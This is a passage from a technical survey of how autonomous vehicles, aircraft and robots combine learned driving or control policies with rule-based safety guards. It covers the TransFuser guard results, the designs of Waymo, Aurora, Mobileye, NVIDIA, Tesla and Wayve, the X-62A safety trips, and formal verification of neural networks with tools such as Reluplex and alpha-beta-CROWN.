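Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, tested a filter of this kind on an existing end-to-end policy. The team, from the Universidad de Antioquia in Colombia and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, used TransFuser v6 (TFv6), a network that combines camera, lidar and radar data. They did not retrain it. Their guard reads the network's proposed command just before it reaches the simulated car and applies five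 rules:

- **Planned path:** do not accelerate towards a solid obstacle on the planned path, and brake if the gap becomes shorter than an RSS-style stopping distance.
- **Speed limit:** accelerate less near the limit and brake mildly if necessary.
- **Red light:** stop if the remaining distance no longer allows the car to continue safely.
- **Pedestrian:** yield early to anyone who is in the crossing area ahead or about to enter it.
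- **Steering:** allow less steering at higher speeds, so that the tyres keep their grip.

The first four all set an upper limit on a single throttle and brake command, so they cannot conflict. The guard applies the lowest limit, which satisfies the others, just as waiting satisfies every rule that forbids entering a junction. RSS has the same property because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compute a limit for each nearby vehicle separately and take the lowest. They warn that this would fail if they also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approaches fast from behind.

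Most of the limits come from the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time, √(2 × braking × distance). With a stop line 20 metres away and braking at 4 m/s², this is 12.6 m/s, so a car travelling at 15 m/s has to brake. For obstacles, the guard checks only a corridor around the network's planned path, because a fixed box in front of the car would make it brake for parked cars on bends.

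The team ran the guarded network three times on each route in Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other changes them.

| Result (%) | TFv6 alone | TFv6 with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| Success rate, familiar scenes | 93.3 | 92.3 |
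| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Routes with a collision with fixed objects | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Routes with a minimum-speed infraction | 72.3 | 92.0 |

In unfamiliar scenes, the guarded network succeeded in about 32 more of the 300 runs. In familiar scenes, a score that balances success rate against route progress fell by 2.5%. The team attributes this drop to unnecessary interventions, because a guard that only slows the car cannot improve driving that was already safe. The drop was larger on another benchmark, Bench2Drive, where the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

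Minimum-speed infractions, which the simulator records when a car drives too slowly for the traffic around it, became almost universal, and timeouts rose by five to eight percentage points. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different outcomes. That distinction is sensible for comparing crashes, but a car that drives too slowly on nine routes out of ten would have trouble in real traffic.

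The team describes the comparison as the same network with and without the guard, but it ran only the guarded version itself. It took the figures for TFv6 alone from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so any difference between the two test set-ups would look like an effect of the guard. The improvement in unfamiliar scenes is large enough that such a difference is unlikely to explain all of it.

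### Perception, stopping and better paths

The KAUST guard takes most of its information from the network it checks, including the detected objects, the map of the scene and the planned path. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the guard may miss the pedestrian too and allow the network's command. This falls short of Sha's condition that faults in the complex component must not affect the simple one. The guard also reads radar directly and brakes for any solid object on the planned path, whether or not the network recognises it. In one test, this stopped the car from driving into a wall painted to look like open road. This check helps less with objects that radar detects poorly.

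Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose having at least two independent systems that can each detect any object. If each missed one pedestrian in 10,000 and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss the same pedestrian one time in 100 million. Fog or darkness can affect both systems at once, which makes joint misses much more common. Koopman and colleagues add that there is always some chance that a run of bad readings will cause a crash.

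Stopping is also a poor fallback in some places. A sorting program that falls back on a slow method only causes a delay, but a car that stops in the oncoming lane can be hit. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues show a case in which TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane and the guard stopped the car, which the benchmark recorded as a timeout. On a real road, the next driver might not have been able to stop. Under RSS, a driver who hits a stationary car from behind is usually responsible for the crash, but that does not protect the people in the stationary car.

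Talos's emergency braking just before it hit Skynet in the Urban Challenge was a fallback of this kind.

A guard that only limits commands also cannot find a better path. If the network plans to drive into a double-parked van, the guard can stop the car but cannot steer it around the van. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* describes a system with a second planner. A monitor uses explicit rules about lane markings, right of way and the type of each road user to score the risk of an end-to-end network's path. If the risk is too high, a conventional planner calculates a new path. The rules have priorities for when they conflict. For example, a car normally has right of way at a junction but loses it when an ambulance is less than 20 metres away, unless the car is already in the junction.

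In simulated scenes where vehicles, including emergency vehicles, ran a red light, this design had 89% fewer collisions than the network alone. It benefited considerably from the simulator, which supplied the exact speed of every vehicle and identified the emergency vehicles.

The second planner can get past the double-parked van because it can drive the car itself. Its rules decide who goes first at a junction, as a symbolic decision layer would. It also needs a number for the risk of each object and lane marking, which raises the same difficulty Elluswamy had with writing down preferences. A fallback that can only brake is easy to verify but often unhelpful. Letting it drive around obstacles makes it more useful, but engineers then have much more to prove.

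### Checks and rules built into training

Developers can also use safety rules during training, most simply by subtracting points when the network breaks one. This can improve the whole plan, including the path round the van, and it adds no computation while the car is driving. But the network learns to balance the penalty against everything else that earns or loses points. Alshiekh and colleagues note that punishing unsafe actions does not guarantee that the finished policy will avoid them. Even when they train with a shield, they keep it in place afterwards.

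"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" describes two ways to train a learner when a shield replaces its action. The first penalizes the learner for proposing the unsafe action. The second gives it the reward for the shield's safe action. A learner trained the second way can routinely propose unsafe actions, because it is never penalized for them. Both methods work equally well while the shield is operating, but the second puts the car at serious risk if the shield fails.

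Engineers can add a guard after training, as the KAUST team did, even to a network they did not build. However, the network has not been trained to drive with the guard. When the guard stops the car halfway through a manoeuvre, the network may face a situation that its training data hardly covered, which may explain some of the extra timeouts. Training the network with the guard active would expose it to such situations, but the developers would have to repeat part of the training whenever they changed the rules.

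During training in a simulator, rules can use the true position of every pedestrian, so a penalty for hitting hidden pedestrians can teach a network to slow down beside parked vans even when it cannot see anyone there. On the road, a check has only what the sensors and perception software report, so it can produce the same behaviour only if it includes a rule for limited visibility, which RSS tries to provide.

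## How deployed cars, aircraft and robots combine learned policies with checks

The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built has run only in a simulator. Waymo, Aurora and other companies have put related checks into vehicles on public roads, and the US Air Force has flown aircraft with learned pilots inside a safety system that dates from the 1990s. These organizations publish less than academic researchers, so it is often easier to learn that a check exists than how it works.

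### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo described the software in its robotaxis in a post on 9 December 2025. According to Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to show AI researchers how its technology differs from that of its competitors. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the driving network has three trained parts:

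- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. It outputs objects and their attributes, along with learned numerical descriptions that have no names.
- The driving VLM (vision-language model, a network that handles images and text) interprets unusual scenes. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini.
- The world decoder takes the output of the other two, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car.

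Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road that still has room to pass. The VLM can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. A trained network makes that choice in Waymo's car, whereas a symbolic agent would make it in the design Fisher and Dennis favour.

A separate onboard validation layer then checks the path, which is possible because the network outputs objects and road layout in an explicit form. A program could not test whether a path passes through a pedestrian's position using the unnamed numbers alone.

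In August 2026, Waymo added that the layer is itself "AI-based". It tests every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". The layer could be both AI-based and a hard backstop if fixed rules and trained networks handle different checks. For example, a formula can calculate whether the tyres will hold the road on a bend, but a trained network may be better at judging whether someone at the kerb is about to cross, and so whether the car must yield. Waymo does not explain which checks use rules and which use trained networks.

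The main difference between Waymo's layer and the verified agents in earlier sections is that the agents choose an action, while the layer only accepts or rejects a finished path. The Rule 170 agent, for example, decides whether to wait or enter. Rejecting one path does not determine which path the car takes instead, because paths also differ in speed and in their line through the junction, and the network picks both. The layer also cannot correct a network that is too timid. If the network keeps proposing to stand still at a green light, a check on physical limits would not reject the path, because standing still breaks none of them.

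The trained parts also rule out the kind of evidence AJPF provides, because nobody wrote down the conditions a trained validator applies. Waymo's description of the layer does not mention a formal proof.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent in the August post, but according to the December post, the world decoder generates "signals for trajectory validation" as well as the paths themselves. If the layer relies on those signals, one mistake could cause the network to propose a dangerous path and the layer to accept it. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles, and the layer fails to reject one in 100 of these. If the failures are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once every 10 million miles. But if a fifth of the dangerous paths occur because perception missed an object, and the layer uses the same perception, it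 misses those objects too, and a dangerous path gets through about once every 480,000 miles.

Waymo has not explained what the car does after a path is rejected. The car could request another path from the network, switch to a simpler planner or brake. As the last section showed, these fallbacks have very different weaknesses.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems" could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Waymo has tried such systems, so his view is informed, but he gave no figures. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo.

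### Aurora's invariants

Aurora runs driverless trucks in the southern United States. By the end of June 2026 they had covered nearly 440,000 miles without a driver, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, was first author of the paper on Boss.

Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, no longer thinks that logical rules can do most of the driving. In his example of a lane change on a motorway, the driver has to judge whether a small gap is big enough, whether another driver has slowed to make room, and whether an approaching exit justifies pushing in. He sees no simple set of statements that gives the right answer. But traffic law also contains hard rules, such as stopping at red lights, which Aurora writes into the software as "invariants". It trains the rest on recordings of expert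 drivers.

Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains how the two fit together. Many times a second, the software proposes a broad set of paths, leaving out any that a truck could not physically drive. It then scores the paths and follows the one with the highest score. The score comes mostly from training, which adjusts a reward R so that the paths the experts took become the most probable. In the standard form of the model Bagnell names, the probability of each path is:

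P(path) = e^R(path) / Σ e^R(other)

The sum covers all the proposed paths, including the one being scored. Suppose a truck approaches an empty junction with a stop sign, and the software proposes either stopping fully, with a reward of 0, or rolling through slowly, with a reward of 3. Then e⁰ = 1 and e³ ≈ 20.1, so the model gives stopping a probability of about 5% and rolling through about 95%. A ranker trained on drivers who roll through stop signs would choose to roll through. If stopping is an invariant, the software discards the rolling path and the truck stops.

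Aurora's rules act before the system chooses an action, whereas Waymo's layer acts afterwards. A rule that removes options determines the outcome only when it leaves a single option.

Bagnell uses "invariant" in the computer science sense of a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves. His example is that the truck never leaves the roadway. To guarantee this, the software needs a proposed path at each step that stays on the road and ends where another such path exists. Shield builders compute a winning region for the same reason. Neither Bagnell nor Urmson publishes such a calculation for the truck.

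They also don't say what happens when every proposed path breaks an invariant. Bagnell says Aurora has invariants for very rare events, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way on a motorway, because expert drivers may never have encountered them. Suppose the only way to avoid that vehicle is to drive off the road. If the ranker discards every path that breaks an invariant, it has nothing left to choose. If it only lowers their scores, the truck can leave the road, but then staying on the road is not an invariant in Bagnell's sense. Talos had the same problem when its planner treated the lane boundary as absolute.

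The rules also need named facts. Bagnell notes that nobody can write "don't depart the roadway" unless the software has a meaningful notion of a roadway. Aurora therefore keeps internal predictions that engineers can read. *AI Transparency* (Bagnell, 2024) describes a truck that fails to move off at a green light, and engineers who want to know why. The truck may have missed the light, misread its colour, expected another car to run its own red light, or had everything right and decided badly. With a network that only outputs driving commands, Bagnell says, the engineers could only add data, retrain it and hope that this fixed the problem.

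Bagnell also argues that readable predictions need exponentially less test data. Suppose the software makes six predictions, each with ten kinds of situation to test. Testing the predictions one at a time takes 60 kinds of test, while testing every combination takes a million. This is a strong argument for testing perception in parts. It is a weaker argument for testing the choice of path that way, because the right path depends on the combination, as in the double-parked van example. Aurora also built and tested fully end-to-end versions of its driver. Bagnell describes lessons from them but gives no results that would let an outsider compare the designs.

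Aurora uses explicit rules to make some decisions. According to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the software will not drive outside approved conditions, which include road types and speeds. Such limits can significantly restrict operations. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says that bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, before an update allowed the trucks to drive in rain, fog and heavy wind.

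A separate fault management system monitors the components of Aurora's truck and matches each failure to a preset response, such as pulling over after a tyre bursts. Where possible, the truck stops at a chosen spot off the motorway instead of on the shoulder. This is a more useful fallback than braking in the lane, but it departs from the Simplex pattern because the motion planner normally plots the path to the stopping place.

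Aurora presents its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Edge Case (2026), a safety company that describes itself as Aurora's partner in the work, audited the safety case for three months and found it well structured and in line with industry practice. The audit supports the quality of the argument as a whole but does not prove that the truck always keeps its invariants.

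### Mobileye and NVIDIA

Mobileye invented RSS, so its architecture has the clearest formal content. The company rejects a single end-to-end network. Its *Compound AI* describes dedicated components for sensing, planning and acting, and its *Driving the physical AI evolution* lists a "learned driving policy" and "mathematical safety models" side by side. In a January 2025 presentation, chief executive Amnon Shashua divided errors into four types, each with its own method, and assigned RSS to planning errors, such as misjudging what another driver intends (Driving Vision News, *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, 2025). RSS therefore does not have to catch pedestrians that perception misses.

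Mobileye has also added a slower layer that reasons about the scene, which Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* calls "Slow Think". It can make the car more cautious, discourage overtaking or favour giving way, but it never sends a steering or braking command. Shashua does not regard it as safety-critical.

Mobileye's arrangement reverses the one Fisher, Dennis and Webster proposed, in which the verified part makes the high-level choices. Mobileye lets an unverified layer, "Slow Think", influence those choices and uses the mathematical rules of RSS to limit the car's distances and speeds. If a pedestrian is crossing and "Slow Think" fails to recommend giving way, RSS should still make the car brake, provided perception detects the pedestrian. RSS would not prevent a wrong choice that breaks no distance rule, such as blocking a junction.

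Mobileye has published the formulas, but the published descriptions omit the braking and response values its cars use. In May 2026, Mobileye announced in *AV Safety* that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had certified its safety approach for Level 4. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within set conditions and does not need a person ready to take over.

NVIDIA describes its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a dual-stack architecture, with an end-to-end driving system and a "parallel classical safety stack" that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The software is currently a driver-assistance product, which NVIDIA classes as "Level 2++", so a human driver can override it.

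Accounts differ on what the learned half contains. Turing Post, citing NVIDIA's Ali Kani, says it is Alpamayo and that the classical half is Halos, NVIDIA's safety system. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* reports that Alpamayo, whose first version has 10 billion parameters, does not run directly in vehicles, and that developers use it to train smaller networks for the cars. Both accounts can be roughly right if people also call the smaller networks "Alpamayo". The name "Halos" is also broad. In NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, it covers the operating system, hardware protection and inspection as well as "independent safety checks" on the driving model. A manufacturer that advertises Halos has therefore not told buyers which rules the car applies.

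The most important missing detail is how the two stacks interact. The classical stack might only reject the network's paths. It might also propose its own, with a selector choosing between the two stacks' paths, or take over only when the network fails. In the last two arrangements the classical stack can drive, so someone would have to show that switching between planners in the middle of a manoeuvre is safe.

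### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla and Wayve present the learned network as the driver. Urmson predicted in 2024 that no system advertised as end-to-end would be end-to-end in practice, because developers would have to patch its output, for instance to make the car stop at stop signs. He sells a competing product, so his prediction is weak evidence about what Tesla's and Wayve's cars contain.

Public evidence about Tesla's system covers its results more than its components. Tesla's *Article 39*, published under European rules that allow exemptions for new vehicle technology, summarizes studies of the company's supervised system, FSD. It reports that automatic emergency braking activated 74–84% less often with FSD than in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. This suggests that emergency braking remains available while the network drives, and the braking is the closest thing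 to a separate check that these studies show. They do not establish whether a fixed rule or another trained network triggers the braking, or whether it can overrule FSD's steering.

The explicit collision checks that Elluswamy mentioned are used for training in simulation. In the supervised version, the driver is the documented fallback. Tesla's robotaxis without an employee on board have no driver to act as the fallback, and the company's public descriptions of its network do not identify a rule-based component that does so. It is unclear from these descriptions whether those cars use any non-learned checks.

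Understanding AI tentatively links the "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram to an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem that Wayve described in a 2024 post. Wayve uses simulation to enrich that subsystem's "latent representations", which are patterns of numbers that a network learns, and says it can add information from other kinds of sensor. The subsystem therefore appears to be at least partly trained. Wayve's description doesn't mention any fixed rules, such as a minimum distance or a ban on running red lights.

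Both companies' cars may have such rules even though neither company has described them. Understanding AI suggests that both may play down their systems' modular parts because investors like the simplicity of a single network. But regulators cannot take a check into account if nobody has described it.

### The X-62A

The clearest case of a fixed safety system around changing learned software is the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight-control software. In September 2023, learned programs flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme.

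The aircraft received new computers in 2022 so that it could run trained models. According to The Air Current, its system of "safety trips", which engineers had proven in the late 1990s, stayed the same. The system monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft in a safe operating range. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. They could revise the learned pilots this often partly because the safety trips do not depend on how those pilots work. This independence is the main attraction of the Simplex architecture.

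A safety pilot was also aboard and could take control if anything went wrong (DARPA, 2023). The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in about 1.1 seconds, so the safety pilot would have needed to act well before they were that close.

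The first flights showed why the teams wanted protection that did not rely on simulation. DARPA reported no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results, as it had expected. The trips and the safety pilot still protected the crew when the learned pilot met conditions that its training had not reproduced.

The X-62A supports the case for fixed limits, but the evidence applies only partly to cars. An aircraft can measure its own speed and attitude directly, whereas the most dangerous mistake at a junction may be a failure to detect a pedestrian. Programme staff also controlled the test conditions tightly, and Aerospace America describes a safety pilot as part of the plan even for the Air Force secretary's demonstration flight. The X-62A's trips also do not choose tactics, unlike the unmanned-aircraft agent that Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified, which had rules for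 which way to turn when another aircraft approached head-on.

### Learned robot policies

In robots, the corresponding design puts a learned policy above a conventional controller that limits force and speed. If the policy outputs a speed of 1 metre per second for an arm and the limit is 0.25, the controller reduces the speed to 0.25. For a moving part with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, this cuts the kinetic energy (½mv²) from 2 joules to 0.125. Engineers can check the speed limit without understanding the policy.

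Limiting a robot's speed makes a collision with a person less harmful but does not ensure that the robot's task is sensible. An arm moving slowly can still pour hot liquid over someone. Stopping can also be dangerous for a two-legged robot, which has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. A humanoid therefore needs a fallback that brings it into a stable position, which is harder to prove safe than switching off a motor.

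Public evidence about this arrangement in working robots is thin. Hernández Dalas (2026) reports in *NVIDIA releases Halos, a full-stack safety system for robotics* that Agility Robotics is the first company to use Halos in humanoids, and that its robots work in factories and warehouses for customers including Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. The announcement shows commercial demand for a safety system around such robots, but it doesn't establish which of their movements are learned or which force and speed limits they apply.

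### Where each system falls

The table runs from Boss, the 2007 race car, in which rules choose the behaviour, to designs with no documented rules. Those designs may still contain rules that their developers have not described publicly.

| Position | System | Learned | Explicit | Last word | Unpublished or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules choose | Boss | None of the behaviour rules | Turn-taking, gaps, recovery | Hand-written planner | Formal proof of the behaviour layer |
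| Rules choose where to drive and remove options on the road | Aurora | Perception, most of the ranking | Invariants, operating limits, fault responses | Ranker, subject to the invariants | What happens when every path breaks an invariant |
| Rules veto or take over | NVIDIA in the Mercedes CLA | End-to-end driving system | Classical safety stack | Human driver | How the two stacks interact |
| Rules veto | Mobileye | Driving policy | RSS | RSS, for planning errors | Values used in the formulas |
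| Rules veto | X-62A | Combat pilot | More than 200 limits | Safety trips and safety pilot | Detailed limits |
| Rules and learned parts veto | Waymo | Driving network, parts of the validator | Physical constraints, traffic laws | Validation layer | Division of work in the layer, action after a veto |
| Unclear | Agility's humanoids | Unclear | Halos safety system | Unclear | Force and speed limits |
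| No documented rules | Wayve | Driving network, apparently the emergency reflex | None described | Supervising driver, where present | Function of the "safety expert" |
| No documented rules | Tesla | Driving network | None described for choosing or vetoing paths | Driver in the supervised version, apparently the network in robotaxis | What triggers emergency braking, any check on the network's path |

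## Verifying the neural network itself

Tesla and Wayve may have rules in their cars that outsiders cannot inspect. If engineers could prove that a trained network never plans a path into a pedestrian, the car would not need such rules, a separate symbolic decision layer, or a runtime check. The proof could also cover how fast the car creeps forward at a left turn, because it would apply to the network's actual output rather than to a choice between "wait" and "enter".

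### Properties and counterexamples

After training, a network's weights stay fixed, so the network is an ordinary calculation. In the simplest kind, each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and applies an activation function. The most widely used one, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

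A verifier is a program that tests a property of this form, where N is the network:

for every input x in a set X, the output N(x) lies in a set Y

For a braking controller, X might contain every combination of a distance below 20 metres and a speed above 10 metres a second, and Y every command that brakes at 4 m/s² or harder. The verifier searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in X. Testing could not establish this, because X contains infinitely many inputs.

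The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each one is either active, when it outputs its input unchanged, or inactive, when it outputs zero. If the verifier knows which case applies to every ReLU, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find a counterexample or rule one out. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, and every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

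Reluplex is a constraint solver. It treats the total entering each ReLU and the value leaving it as two separate variables, lets them be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. The Reluplex team often found that the solver could settle all the ReLUs after splitting only about 10% of them. Marabou, a 2019 successor to Reluplex, is also a constraint solver.

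The other main family uses bound propagation. The verifier calculates a range for each node from the ranges in the previous layer until it reaches the output. It splits the problem only if the final range is too wide to prove the property.

### A network with two ReLUs

This network is small enough to verify by hand:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1

Suppose the property is that y is never negative. The simplest form of bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each node:

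- The first ReLU receives values from 0 to 1 and outputs 0 to 1.
- The second receives values from −0.5 to 0.5 and outputs 0 to 0.5.
- The lowest possible y is therefore 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1.

The property is true, but these bounds do not prove it. For y to be −0.5, x would have to be 0 in the first ReLU and 1 in the second. The calculation allows this because it does not record that both depend on the same x.

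Splitting the range at x = 0.5 proves the property. Below 0.5, the second ReLU outputs 0, so y = x, which is at least 0. Above 0.5, the first ReLU outputs at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5, so y is again at least 0. A constraint solver reaches the same result by looking for an x that makes y negative and finding a contradiction both when the second ReLU is active and when it is inactive.

alpha-beta-CROWN, the leading verifier, starts with better bounds. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. Over this range, the second ReLU never exceeds the line 0.5x, so:

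y ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x ≥ 0

This proves the property without a split. For the line underneath, any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, because ReLU(z) ≥ αz for every z. The choice affects the upper bound on y:

y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

With α = 0, this gives y ≤ 1. With α = 1, it gives y ≤ 0.5, which is the true maximum.

| Method | Lowest y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ranges | −0.5 | 1 |
| Simple ranges, split at x = 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
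| Straight lines, α = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Straight lines, α = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| True values | 0 | 0.5 |

The "alpha" in the tool's name refers to adjusting these slopes automatically, and the "beta" refers to a way of including the splits in the bounds. In a deep network the lines become less accurate with every layer, so the verifier still has to keep splitting wherever the bounds are too loose.

### ACAS Xu

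The founding case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that the table was too large for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and angle to the other aircraft, the other aircraft's heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot rule out faults between the tested points.

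They used Reluplex to check ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time for solved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" with an aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| Strong right turn if an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
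| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advice in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | – |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The last counterexample was an input where the network disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to correct this by retraining. The 35 counterexamples in the fourth row arose because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The team decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the error was in the property rather than the networks. As with the conflicting ambulance rules at the junction, the computer can find the disagreement, but a person has to decide what the machine should do.

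ACAS Xu was unusually suitable for verification because its inputs are five named quantities, so "directly ahead" is a range of distances and angles. It also had a table of correct answers to compare the networks with. A network that drives from camera images lacks both the named inputs and the table.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Verification has become much faster since 2017. Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which had 16 main benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*) and 24 in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN came first. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The ACAS Xu problems now have a limit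 of 116 seconds each, and the tool proved each of the first 14 on the list in under 2.5 seconds.

The results for networks that process images are more mixed:

| Network | Size | Property | alpha-beta-CROWN's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, which classifies photographs | 138 million parameters | The label survives small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | Proved 18 of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters each | The label survives a change of 1/255 in any pixel values | Proved 123 of 200 |
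| Simplified YOLO object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still identifies the object | Proved 66 of 72 |
| Three traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The label survives small changes in pixel values | Counterexamples for 36 of 45, no proofs |
| Generators of images of a car ahead, joined to a distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million parameters | The estimate stays close to the distance requested | 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples in 21 |

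The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. If the permitted changes to a photograph are tiny, most ReLUs in even a huge network stay in the same case, so the verifier has few ReLUs left to split into separate cases. Transformers, which many recent driving networks use, are harder to verify because they multiply variable quantities together. The two transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

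The traffic-sign results are the most relevant to driving. One of the networks classified 96% of the German test signs correctly, but no tool in the competition proved that any of the three would keep its answer under the specified changes. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network classified 83.5% of small test images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0% when each pixel value could change by 2/255. Training the same design for changes of 8/255 reduced these figures to 57.2% and 35.5%.

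A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, 10 from ACT and one from alpha-beta-CROWN. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a wrong proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

Rounding errors also cause tools to disagree. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, alpha-beta-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one problem had both a proof and a counterexample. This is probably because the rules accept a counterexample that works only within a rounding tolerance of 0.0001 but don't let it overturn another tool's proof. The organisers want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which a safety case would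 also need.

### From one output to a whole manoeuvre

The properties so far concern one output at one moment. Proving that an aircraft never receives "clear of conflict" while another is directly ahead does not prove that the two will miss each other. The advice could switch between left and right, or the turn could come too late. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advice avoids a collision. Other researchers later tested the system over time in "Neural network compression of ACAS Xu early prototype is unsafe" (2022), which is cited in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025).

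Safety over time needs a model of the vehicle and its surroundings as well as the network:

next state = f(state, controller(image(state, conditions)))

Here f is the physics of the vehicle, and "image" stands for what the camera would record from that position in those conditions. The verifier starts with a set of states, calculates a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this until the manoeuvre ends. If none of the sets contains a collision, the system is safe under the model. Each calculation makes the set slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. If every step made the set 1% larger than necessary, it would be more than ten times too large after 238 steps, and might include a collision that could never happen.

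The standard small example is TaxiNet, a network from an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway using camera images. Researchers usually verify a reduced version, TinyTaxiNet, which takes grayscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. The network estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, and a rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line for 16 seconds while taxiing at 5 metres a second.

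Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced the accumulated excess by joining several steps of the loop into one large network and verifying them together. The earlier method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes a different approach to TaxiNet, in which engineers measure how often it errs on Boeing's images, separately in bright and dark conditions, and calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the centre line. This approach produces an error rate, whereas Cai and colleagues aim to cover every case in their model.

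The most advanced example from driving is an emergency braking system. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) examined a car approaching a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres a second. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to determine whether the system was safe in each one for the whole 11.9-second approach.

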